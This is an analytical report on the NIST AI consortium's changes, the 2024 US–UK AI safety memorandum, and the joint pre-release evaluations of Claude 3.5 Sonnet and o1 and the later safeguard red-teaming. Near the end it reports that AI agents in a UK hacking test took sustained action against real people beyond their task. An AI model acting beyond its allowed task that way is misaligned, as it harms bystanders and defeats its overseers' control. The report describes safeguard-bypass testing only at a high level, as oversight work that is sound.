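In early March 2025, six weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, NIST sent members a revised agreement. In it, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier version had strongly encouraged work on discrimination by AI models, including discrimination based on race, gender, age and economic status. The new administration regarded such work as a source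 of "ideological bias", which Trump's Executive Order 14179 on AI aimed to eliminate. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive was beginning to reach NIST's scientists and outside partners, and asked how it would affect the study of powerful AI systems.

The consortium seems to have done little over the following year. On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised its research programme. The notice cites the 2020 law on AI, Trump's order and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan in place of Biden's order. NIST said the group would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which implies that they had largely stopped.

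The consortium now has six task groups:

- **Testing and validation:** drafts of standards, which NIST will pass to the private bodies that write them, for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose
- **Risks and validity:** tools for assessing the effects of AI, for use in ARIA
- **Evaluation methods:** a survey of the gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI
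- **Bias and limitations:** work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack
- **Documentation:** standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests
- **Chemical and biological security:** a group from the original consortium, which NIST is restarting

The terminology therefore changed more than the subject matter. Members still work on dangerous capabilities and some kinds of bias, but the bias group's purpose is to make language models useful for intelligence analysis, whereas the earlier agreement addressed bias that might lead AI to treat people unfairly.

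NIST changed its vocabulary again in the autumn, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" on the page for applicants, which it updated on 20 October 2026. The likely reason is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. NASA is also rewording its communications because of that order, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024; updated November 2026). The 17 areas of expertise in the 2023 notice have become 11. The list now includes security vulnerabilities, but no longer includes safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, research on how people and AI work together, or research on AI's social setting.

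The membership has shrunk too. The list that NIST updated on the same day has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the AFL-CIO's institute, the research group Data & Society, Stanford and the AI company Hugging Face are no longer on it. NIST gives no reasons. Some groups may have objected to the new direction, but Bank of America, Pfizer and Visa have gone as well, and some members may simply not have returned the amendment they had to sign to stay. Names added since the launch include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Elon Musk's xAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted that institute's absence in 2024.

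### Companies and their own tests

The obvious objection to the consortium is that companies were helping to write the measures others would use to judge them. This matters even if a developer acts in good faith, because it knows which tests its models do well on and may sincerely believe that those are the good tests. It can also afford to send staff to every working group, unlike a small charity with the opposite view.

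The usual reply is that NIST's guidance is voluntary and that anyone can comment on it. NIST, not the consortium, decides what to publish, and the institute's successor there still releases drafts for public comment. A recent example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Companies also have most of the knowledge needed to write such guidance. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told NIST in 2024 that common standards required industry, government and civil society to work together.

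The point about voluntary guidance was weaker in 2024 than it is now. Biden's order required developers to report on tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidelines, and the consortium's tasks included red-teaming guidance. Members could therefore have influenced what they had to report about themselves. That problem ended with the order, although Congress or a government buyer could still make voluntary guidance a requirement.

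Public comment helps, but it comes after NIST has written a draft. Outsiders can object to what is in the draft, but without records of the consortium's meetings they cannot tell which companies asked for it or what NIST left out at a member's request. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but its current page for applicants no longer includes those words.

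The amended agreement also limits members to one approved paragraph about the consortium. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance. These rules should prevent companies from presenting membership as an endorsement, but they also make it hard for a dissatisfied member to tell the public that industry has too much influence. That makes the loss of several independent critics since 2024 more serious.

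### No British model

Britain seems to have had no equivalent consortium. The British government picked the Frontier AI Taskforce's partners for particular work rather than inviting every interested organisation to apply. One of those partners, ARC Evals, joined the American consortium under its new name, METR. The UK institute then concentrated on building its own team. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and had tested publicly available models itself and released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

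The consortium's form came from NIST, not from Britain. The agency's cybersecurity centre, which dates from 2012, brings in outside partners through CRADAs, and NIST uses the same kind of agreement for a consortium on food safety. Having a ready-made contract helps explain how the agency moved so fast. NIST created its web page for applicants on 31 October 2023, five days after Sunak's speech and a day before Harris's.

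## The memorandum of April 2024

Members of the consortium signed research agreements with NIST, but the American and British governments used a looser document, a memorandum of understanding, for the partnership between their institutes. Governments use such memoranda to record what they plan to do together, usually without taking on legal duties. Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. It took effect immediately and fulfilled a promise Raimondo had made in November.

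### The terms

The next day, the British government published a short summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). It gives the general aim as an "interoperable programme of work", which presumably means each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results. It then lists five activities for the institutes and includes a passage on other countries.

The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes. This is the most substantial item, because two tests of the same skill can give quite different results if the testers word the questions differently or give the model different tools. But the summary contains no promise that the institutes would run identical tests, or that one would accept the other's findings.

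They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. This was the only item with a number attached, and it had no deadline. The choice was cautious, since the governments could test such a model without asking its developer for early access. Their first joint evaluation was more ambitious, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests on a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

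The item on joint research lists no topics. Its aims are to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment", which seems to mean bringing the two countries' policies on AI and society closer. In a joint interview with Raimondo, reported in Insurance Journal's *US, Britain Announce Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety, Testing* (2024), Donelan spoke of "dividing and conquering" the work and specialising, but the summary does not assign any area to either institute.

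The institutes intended to share information across all their activities, but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". They intended only to "explore" staff exchanges.

The two governments said they remained committed to developing similar collaborations with other countries. They intended to work with these countries on international standards for safety testing and for the development, deployment and use of frontier models. In her speech at the signing, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo looked forward to a global network of government-backed scientific bodies, which might include organisations other than safety institutes.

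The full text does not appear to be public. The British government's web page on the memorandum gives only the summary and has not changed since 2 April 2024. Britain does not publish such memoranda or register them at the United Nations, according to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*. In *Treaties* (2026), a parliamentary answer, the Foreign Office minister Malhotra said that the Foreign Office keeps no central list of them and that departments sometimes tell Parliament about important ones in a written statement. Donelan did so on 16 April, but her statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), repeats the five activities almost word for word.

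American law is stricter. A 2022 amendment, described in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), requires the State Department to send Congress any non-binding instrument that could reasonably have a significant impact on foreign policy, and to publish most of them. The department posts the texts online monthly. If officials judged the AI memorandum significant enough, its text should be among them. Public interest was one of the factors they had to weigh, and there was presumably some, since the event involved two ministers and a press release.

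The summary covers only "key elements", so the missing text may include clauses on confidentiality, money or withdrawal. A later US–UK memorandum on technology, signed in September 2025 and published in full as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, has several such clauses. It creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, after 180 days unless they agree on another date.

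### What kind of document it was

The two governments could have used a more demanding instrument. The table compares the main options.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Role of the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes, in international law | The US Senate must consent. The British government must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it |
| Binding executive agreement (a US category) | Yes, in international law | Congress receives the text, but the Senate does not vote on it as a treaty |
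| Research contract | Yes, in domestic law | Usually none |
| Non-binding memorandum | No | Congress receives the text if it is significant enough. The British government need not notify Parliament |

*Treaty*, a UK Parliament guide to procedure, describes the commitments in such memoranda as political rather than legal. The House of Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, but it has no established way to express a view on a memorandum. In *Treaties*, another ministerial answer, Chapman (2026) says the British government treats memoranda like other expressions of policy. A later government can therefore drop one as it would any other policy.

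The title "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether an agreement is legally binding. The State Department's old drafting advice, *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, warns that the United States has signed memoranda that it considers binding. Under English contract law, too, a document with that name is a contract if it has the basic elements of one, as the University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* cautions staff. For international agreements, the American test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) is whether the parties intend to be legally bound.

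Drafters show that intention through their verbs. The State Department's guidance advises against "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a non-binding text and recommends "intend to" instead. British drafters often use "will" in such texts, according to a table of terms from the Council of Europe, but American officials avoid it because it can look like a binding promise. The summary of the AI memorandum uses "intend" for all five activities. The governments "remain committed" to finding other partners, which sounds firmer, but they named no country and set no date.

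In the US Department of Commerce's press release *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Donelan called the memorandum an "agreement" and Raimondo spoke of a "partnership". American officials try to keep the word "agreement" for binding texts. A minister's loose use of the word would not make the memorandum binding, and nothing published suggests that either government thought it was.

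Under the memorandum, the institutes only "intend" to share information, so neither has a duty to do so. An official who withheld a test result for no good reason would break a political promise at most. The institutes may also share only what laws and contracts allow, even if both want to share more. An official who passed on a company's secrets could break the law or a contract.

A non-binding text also limits what governments can arrange. *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a 2025 US government submission to the United Nations' International Law Commission, explains that cooperation needs a binding agreement if it has to allocate intellectual property or oblige someone to pay. Giving visiting staff legal immunities generally requires one too. The institutes could plan a test together under the memorandum, but they would need a separate binding agreement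 to secure enforceable rights to the software or a guaranteed contribution to computing costs.

### Three hard cases

If a company gave an unreleased model to the UK institute but not to the US institute, the memorandum would not entitle the UK institute to pass it on. This situation is realistic, since Anthropic shared a new model with the UK institute before launch, according to MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. The memorandum's published clause covers "information", not models, and contracts override it. If the company had let testers use the model only through its own servers, the UK institute would have no copy to pass on.

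However, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, which Donelan issued with her department and the UK institute on the institute's website, lists "share model access" among the things the two institutes had signed up to. This may be evidence of a clause missing from the summary, or the wording may be careless. Even if the clause exists, it could hardly override a company's contract, because the company did not sign the memorandum.

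Whether the UK institute could share test results is less clear than whether it could share the model itself. It could tell the Americans what it had found if its terms with the company allowed that, and it could describe its general methods more freely. Much therefore depends on documents that the companies negotiate separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes. Some arrangements with companies are not contracts. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, though it leaves any binding agreements in place. Trade secret law would still protect a company without a contract. The company could also refuse to share its next model, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

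Either institute could end staff exchanges without breaching the memorandum. The institutes intended only to explore exchanges, and they could have done that by discussing them in a meeting and deciding against them. Ending an exchange that had already begun might breach a separate secondment contract with the employee or the other institute, for example over pay or notice.

The subheading of the Commerce Department's 2024 announcement made the plan for "expert personnel exchanges" sound firmer than it was, since the text below mentioned only "exploring" them. The 2025 technology memorandum lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" without the word "explore", but the two governments still only "intend" to do it.

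Nothing in the summary entitles Britain to test a model developed in the United States if both the company and the American government are unwilling, or gives the United States a claim to a model built in Britain. The American government could not have promised such access on its own authority, because companies gave models to its institute voluntarily. Britain could not rely much on the chair's statement from Bletchley either, because it left the testing of American models to the United States.

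This gap was less obvious in April 2024 than it was later. Britain already had pledges of access from companies, while the US institute had no testing agreements with any yet, so the Americans seemed to have more to gain from sharing. Donelan told TIME that the US government could "lean on us a little bit" while setting up its institute. But almost all the leading developers were American, so Britain depended on their goodwill and the US government's, and in 2026 British access came into dispute.

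### Goodwill or something more

The memorandum was arguably mainly a statement of goodwill. The summary has no budget, deadlines or procedure for disagreements. The US institute had had a director for less than eight weeks, and SiliconANGLE (2024) described it as not yet formed. Donelan said that the memorandum "formalizes" cooperation that the governments had announced in November. Officials could already talk to their counterparts, and they could ignore the memorandum without legal consequences.

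Defenders can reply that governments routinely cooperate through documents like this because they are quick. A treaty on AI testing might have taken years, and in early 2024 nobody knew which tests would be worth including in one. By signing the memorandum, the two ministers also showed officials that the work was a priority and that they could spend time on it. Donelan's defence to Parliament was more practical: the institutes were already working to align their scientific approaches. But the memorandum made cooperation easier only while both governments wanted it, and did almost nothing to keep either in the partnership if it changed its mind.

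According to SiliconANGLE, Donelan told the Financial Times that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency. The comparison makes the memorandum sound stronger than it was. Intelligence agencies mostly exchange material they have collected themselves, but the institutes were going to study private companies' products, and the two governments could not decide on their own how much the companies would let them see.

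The best argument that the memorandum mattered is that it encouraged the two institutes to develop common methods. If they had built their tests separately, they might have reached different conclusions about the same model only because their methods differed, and companies could have cited whichever result they liked. Raimondo said she wanted the two to stay "aligned and coordinated" as they developed tests and guidelines, which is easier before either side has invested heavily in its own system. Scientists, including many AI researchers, often converge on methods by publishing them, without a government agreement. But institutes cannot publish every detail of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, so a private channel between governments is worth having for such tests.

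It is less clear that the memorandum saved companies from duplicated testing. Companies continued to deal with both institutes, although in principle a developer could have submitted a model once to satisfy both, or each institute could have covered different dangers. Anthropic reports that each institute examined several versions of the same safeguard, a system for blocking attempts to misuse its models. Some of that duplication is useful because two teams trying to break a safeguard may find different weaknesses, and a company might value the second team's work more than the time it would save without it.

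The memorandum seems to have been a model for later agreements, at least Britain's. Two days after the signing, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called it "groundbreaking" in its *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024). By May, the AI Security Institute reported, Donelan had announced a partnership with Canada's institute that also covered shared expertise and secondments. That month, ten countries and the European Union endorsed cooperation on the science of AI safety at a summit in Seoul. Their text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), opens by tracing the effort to Bletchley, so the wider network might well have formed without the US–UK memorandum.

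Britain's memorandum with Australia most closely resembles the April 2024 memorandum. The two governments announced it in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its own institute. It provides for sharing information on AI capabilities and risks and on the best ways to test AI systems. The public version is again a summary, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026).

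## Joint testing in practice

The public summary of the memorandum contains a commitment to a joint test but does not define the term. Two institutes can run the same test on the same model to check whether they can replicate a result. They can also divide the work, with one testing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, and the other its skill at hacking. Or their staff can form a single team with shared tools. Replication makes a result more trustworthy and dividing the work allows more capabilities to be tested, but testers with brief access to a model have little time for both.

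The American and British institutes have published one clear example of replication, a small exercise with Singapore in autumn 2024, and one clear example of division of labour, their work with OpenAI in 2025. Neither has described a combined team. Their two best-known evaluations, of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, fall between replication and division of labour, because each institute ran its own tests, mostly on the same subjects as the other's and partly with the same software.

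### How the US institute got access

The UK institute began testing models before its US counterpart. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The US institute apparently had not tested the model itself.

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding.

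The US institute also planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" the UK institute, so the companies had reason to expect the two institutes to share findings. Neither government could share a company's secrets without that company's consent, a problem that the US–UK memorandum could not solve but this arrangement eased.

### Two models before release

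Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their joint report on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and a second joint report followed on 18 December. In both cases the institutes had what they called a limited period of access before release and gave the developer their initial findings before launch.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The *o1* page in the research group Epoch AI's database ranks OpenAI's model first of the 86 models tracked at its release, but 124th of 248 by 2026.

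The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet in four fields: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with the version released in June and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They tested o1 in every field except safeguards, and compared it with the same models and the upgraded Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, four other American agencies supplied experts for the o1 tests: the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology.

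In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The testing software sent it a description of the task and the tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result, and the model then chose its next step. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit. Before the real tests, staff ran practice tasks, checked the records for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the instructions.

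The table gives the main scores. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models that the institute ran on that test.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
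| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures are reported inconsistently. The best score for improving machine-learning models by a model other than Sonnet is 48% in the first report's summary but 46% in its detailed results. The apprentice-level score for o1 is 46% in the second report's summary but 36% in its results section and in NIST's announcement.

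### What 32.5% meant

The first score in the table comes from Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge the competitor has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system. The US institute gave Sonnet ten tries at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per try. A challenge counted as solved if the model submitted the right flag in at least one try. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges, or 32.5%.

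This counting method is generous. Sonnet solved one challenge in only two of ten attempts, which counted the same as solving it in all ten. Counting each attempt separately lowers Sonnet's overall score to 26.5%. US AISI and UK AISI defend the method by arguing that a user can often tell immediately whether an attempt has worked, and can keep trying until one does. That is true of many attacks, though in a real intrusion repeated failures may also alert the target.

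The best comparison model solved 14 of the 40 challenges (35%), one more than Sonnet. With so few challenges, the standard error of each score is about 7.5 percentage points, so another set of 40 similar challenges could easily have reversed the order.

The competition organisers also recorded how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge, which allows a rough comparison with humans. The hardest challenge that Sonnet solved, by this measure, had taken 75 minutes. None of the models solved any of the sixteen challenges that had taken longer. Sonnet's score of 32.5% therefore means that it could solve about a third of a particular set of competition puzzles, mostly the easier ones, and does not measure its chance of breaking into a company's network.

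### The rest of the results

The UK institute had its own 47 hacking tasks and graded them by the skill they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" would have one to three years of professional experience. Sonnet completed 36% of the apprentice tasks and its predecessor 29%, but there were only 14 of these tasks, so the difference was again a single task. British staff also gave Sonnet hints or corrections as it worked on three tasks it had previously failed, but it still did not complete any of them.

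Of the 47 tasks, 15 were public and 32 private. The US institute relied on public tests in every field. Other researchers can repeat public tests, but a model may have seen the answers in training. The UK institute found slightly lower scores on its private tasks, as expected if some answers had leaked, but it had too few tasks to be sure.

The UK institute did some work in biology but published none of it, so all the published biology results come from the US institute. The US institute tested the models on 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research, and compared them with PhD-level experts. Sonnet did worse than the experts on laboratory protocols, cloning problems and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software for analysing them. With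 similar software, o1 did almost as well as the experts on sequences.

For o1, the US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had earned some of their marks by eliminating wrong options. However, some of the answers they supplied were off by only one unit and received no credit.

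The US institute measured skill at AI development by asking the models to improve other machine-learning models, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. On its scale, 0% is the performance of the starting version and 100% is that of the best human entry. The UK institute used 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from the non-profit METR. Some tasks took a human expert a few minutes, and the longest took about six hours.

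Both institutes tested safeguards on Sonnet and found that people could often get around them, as earlier research had found with other companies' models.

The one clear advance in the second report was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. Because the models all attempted the same challenges, this is better evidence of a real difference than the gap of ten percentage points alone. In other fields, o1 did about as well as the comparison models or worse.

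Some of the weak results may be due to faults in the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied. It had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. Staff wrote workarounds and ran the full tests again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but the problems probably persisted. In a British test with deliberately unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while o1-preview, its less advanced predecessor, succeeded in 73%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests.

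The institutes listed other limits in both reports. They had little time for testing, so real users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. They spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and more attempts might have raised the scores. In the first evaluation, they also tuned their set-up for Sonnet, which made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. Neither report was meant to indicate whether a model was safe to release.

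### Were these tests joint?

Both reports have "joint" in their titles, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately called the testing parallel. The institutes tested the same model over the same period, discussed their methods and findings, and published one report. They ran different tests, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes as "separate but complementary". Both covered the same fields, except that only the US institute published on biology.

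Running separate tests gave the two institutes more evidence about each field, but it made differences in their results hard to interpret. On hacking, for example, o1 beat every other model in the American test but did worse than Sonnet in the British one. The difference might be due to the choice of tasks, the tools each team gave the model, or chance. Repeating the tests would have narrowed down the possible causes.

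The US institute tested the older Sonnet on machine-learning tasks for both reports, and the same model's average score fell from 46% in the first to 30% in the second. For the second report, the institute changed the limits on time and messages, raised the number of tries from five to ten, and averaged over eight tasks instead of nine. Leaving the missing task out of the earlier results would have lowered the score only to 44%, so most of the drop came from chance or other changes in the set-up. The drop was larger than the upgraded Sonnet's 11-point lead over the older one in the first report, which the institute did not consider statistically significant.

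### The pilot with Singapore

In October and November 2024, alongside this work, the American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out a replication for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of government bodies. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept in which technical staff met weekly.

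The tests covered harmless subjects. All three institutes tested the model on primary-school mathematics and on reading, with some reading questions that had no answer. Only the US institute ran a third test, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes expected good scores on the easier tests, but their purpose was to study the testing process rather than the model.

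On the mathematics test, the three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their first scores still differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing their code and records, they traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long a response it allowed. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

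The gap on the reading test was wider and had a different cause. The US institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK institute at 73.3. The US institute had given the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason before answering. None of the three had made a mistake, but they had measured slightly different things, some testing what the model does with basic instructions and others what it can do with careful ones. The second is usually more relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a determined user will also write careful instructions.

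### The promised test on a public model

In their memorandum, the governments had promised at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The pilot fits that description because both institutes ran the same tests on a public model and worked out the differences together. But the network's account does not mention the memorandum, and the pilot was a three-country project that tested school mathematics and reading rather than the dangers that had brought the two governments together. Someone who took the promise to mean a joint safety test could fairly call it unfulfilled.

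The Sonnet evaluation could also count as the joint test of a public model on a literal reading of the memorandum, because both institutes ran their tests on GPT-4o and the older Sonnet for comparison, and the public could already use those models. The institutes do not seem to have published a separate US–UK test of a public model, perhaps because they had little reason to run one. By the autumn they had access to unreleased models, which was harder to get and more useful. In its account of its early work, UK AISI mentions the memorandum alongside the news that it had "begun to operationalise" joint testing with the Americans, without naming a model.

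### Inspect

The two institutes worked together most closely in their use of software. For the Sonnet and o1 evaluations, the US institute adapted Cybench and its machine-learning tasks to Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. In the pilot, the network tried Inspect alongside Moonshot, a Singaporean equivalent, to see how well the two worked together.

A shared framework saves each institute from building its own and lets staff read one another's tests. It also removes some accidental differences, such as in how a model calls a tool. The institutes still have to decide how many tries a model gets and how carefully to word its instructions. In the pilot, such choices could change a score by almost ten points.

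### From scores to repairs

In 2025 both institutes put more of their effort into finding weaknesses that developers could fix. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work on 12 September, and they had organised it differently.

The institutes divided the work of testing OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US institute, by then called CAISI, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and did its main testing after release. It reported two serious flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

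The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. OpenAI gave it models with some protections removed and unreleased versions of the safeguards. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI made changes, and the institute tested again. The institute judged that the safeguards as a whole were substantially stronger by the end.

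Anthropic had both institutes test the same safeguard. Their work overlapped but was not strict replication, since red teams look for whatever they can find instead of following a fixed list of questions. As with OpenAI, the institutes could use versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also gave them internal documents, and at critical times the teams were in touch every day. The company fixed individual weaknesses, and in one case it redesigned part of its safeguards because a patch would have dealt only with the example the testers had found.

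The institutes described this work as a partnership. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the US institute completed its research and evaluations with the UK institute. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the collaboration underscores "the value of UK-US partnership on AI security". Neither institute explained how they shared the work on Anthropic's models.

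The wider network also continued, with a smaller American role in at least one exercise. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test, published in February 2025, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) does not list the United States among the other participants. The same three countries led a test of AI agents that July, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025).

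The United States remained a member, however. The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and focused on testing methods. It completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as building on existing publications, most notably one by NIST. The guide covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable, all of which had caused trouble in the 2024 pilot.

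In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still named the American institute as a technical partner. But the two institutes do not seem to have published another joint report like those on Sonnet and o1.

### What the tests changed

Nothing published suggests that either evaluation in 2024 delayed a release or altered its terms. The institutes published their results four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. The o1 system card, which describes OpenAI's own safety tests, mentions the institutes' work but notes that the results are "not included in this report".

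Some critics found the results alarming. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argues that the Sonnet report revealed "significant shortcomings", citing the model's performance in biology when it could use software. The group was right that tools could change a model's results and that a test without them might have missed this. But Sonnet beat the experts only on multiple-choice questions about sequences, and only slightly. The US institute admitted in the o1 report that it did not know how such scores translated into real danger. To find out, researchers would have to watch people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

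This uncertainty also explains why the institutes had no agreed threshold for stopping a release. A threshold on Cybench would have been arbitrary, because nobody knew what score made a model dangerous. Setting one might also have encouraged developers to train for the test. But without a threshold, a developer could release a model even after it received the worst result the institutes had ever recorded, and the institutes would have no rule on which to base an objection.

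The 2025 repairs answer part of this objection well. Fixing a flaw does not require a threshold, only a developer who agrees that it is a flaw. Finding and fixing flaws also avoids the statistical problems of the 2024 scores, because a single working attack proves that a weakness exists. The evidence for the repairs comes mainly from the companies and the institutes, which all benefit from appearing to cooperate successfully, and outsiders cannot check most of it. But the accounts agree, and they include some embarrassing details about the companies' products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department.

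Lack of time was a serious problem in 2024, as the forum post on the earlier Sonnet had pointed out that June. Its author suspected that the UK institute had only shallow access, and thought that users with more time and better techniques might bring out dangerous abilities the testers had missed. The institutes said much the same about their own testing in later reports. By 2025 the companies were offering deeper access over several months, and OpenAI concluded that ongoing work could yield more than one-off evaluations before a launch. But an institute that spends months on one company's safeguards has fewer people to test those of other companies.

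The voluntary nature of access is harder to remedy. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review misses the period when safeguards can still change before launch. The Trump administration had reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This makes a division of labour fragile. If Britain covers biological safeguards and then loses access, nobody may be covering them unless the Americans have kept up the same skills.

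An institute can also lose capacity through its own mistakes. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Overlap between the institutes is useful when one loses capacity, even though it looks wasteful when both have access and are working.

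Developers say they want government testing to continue. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger American institute. Companies have a practical reason to support this, since one federal tester may be easier to deal with than many states. Their support would be stronger evidence that voluntary testing works if a company had ever held back a model at an institute's request.

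## Whether the institute and the partnership depended on the executive order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The US institute was less than fifteen months old. It had no statutory basis, and much of its work came from the order. If it had depended on the order, it would probably have closed or shrunk within months.

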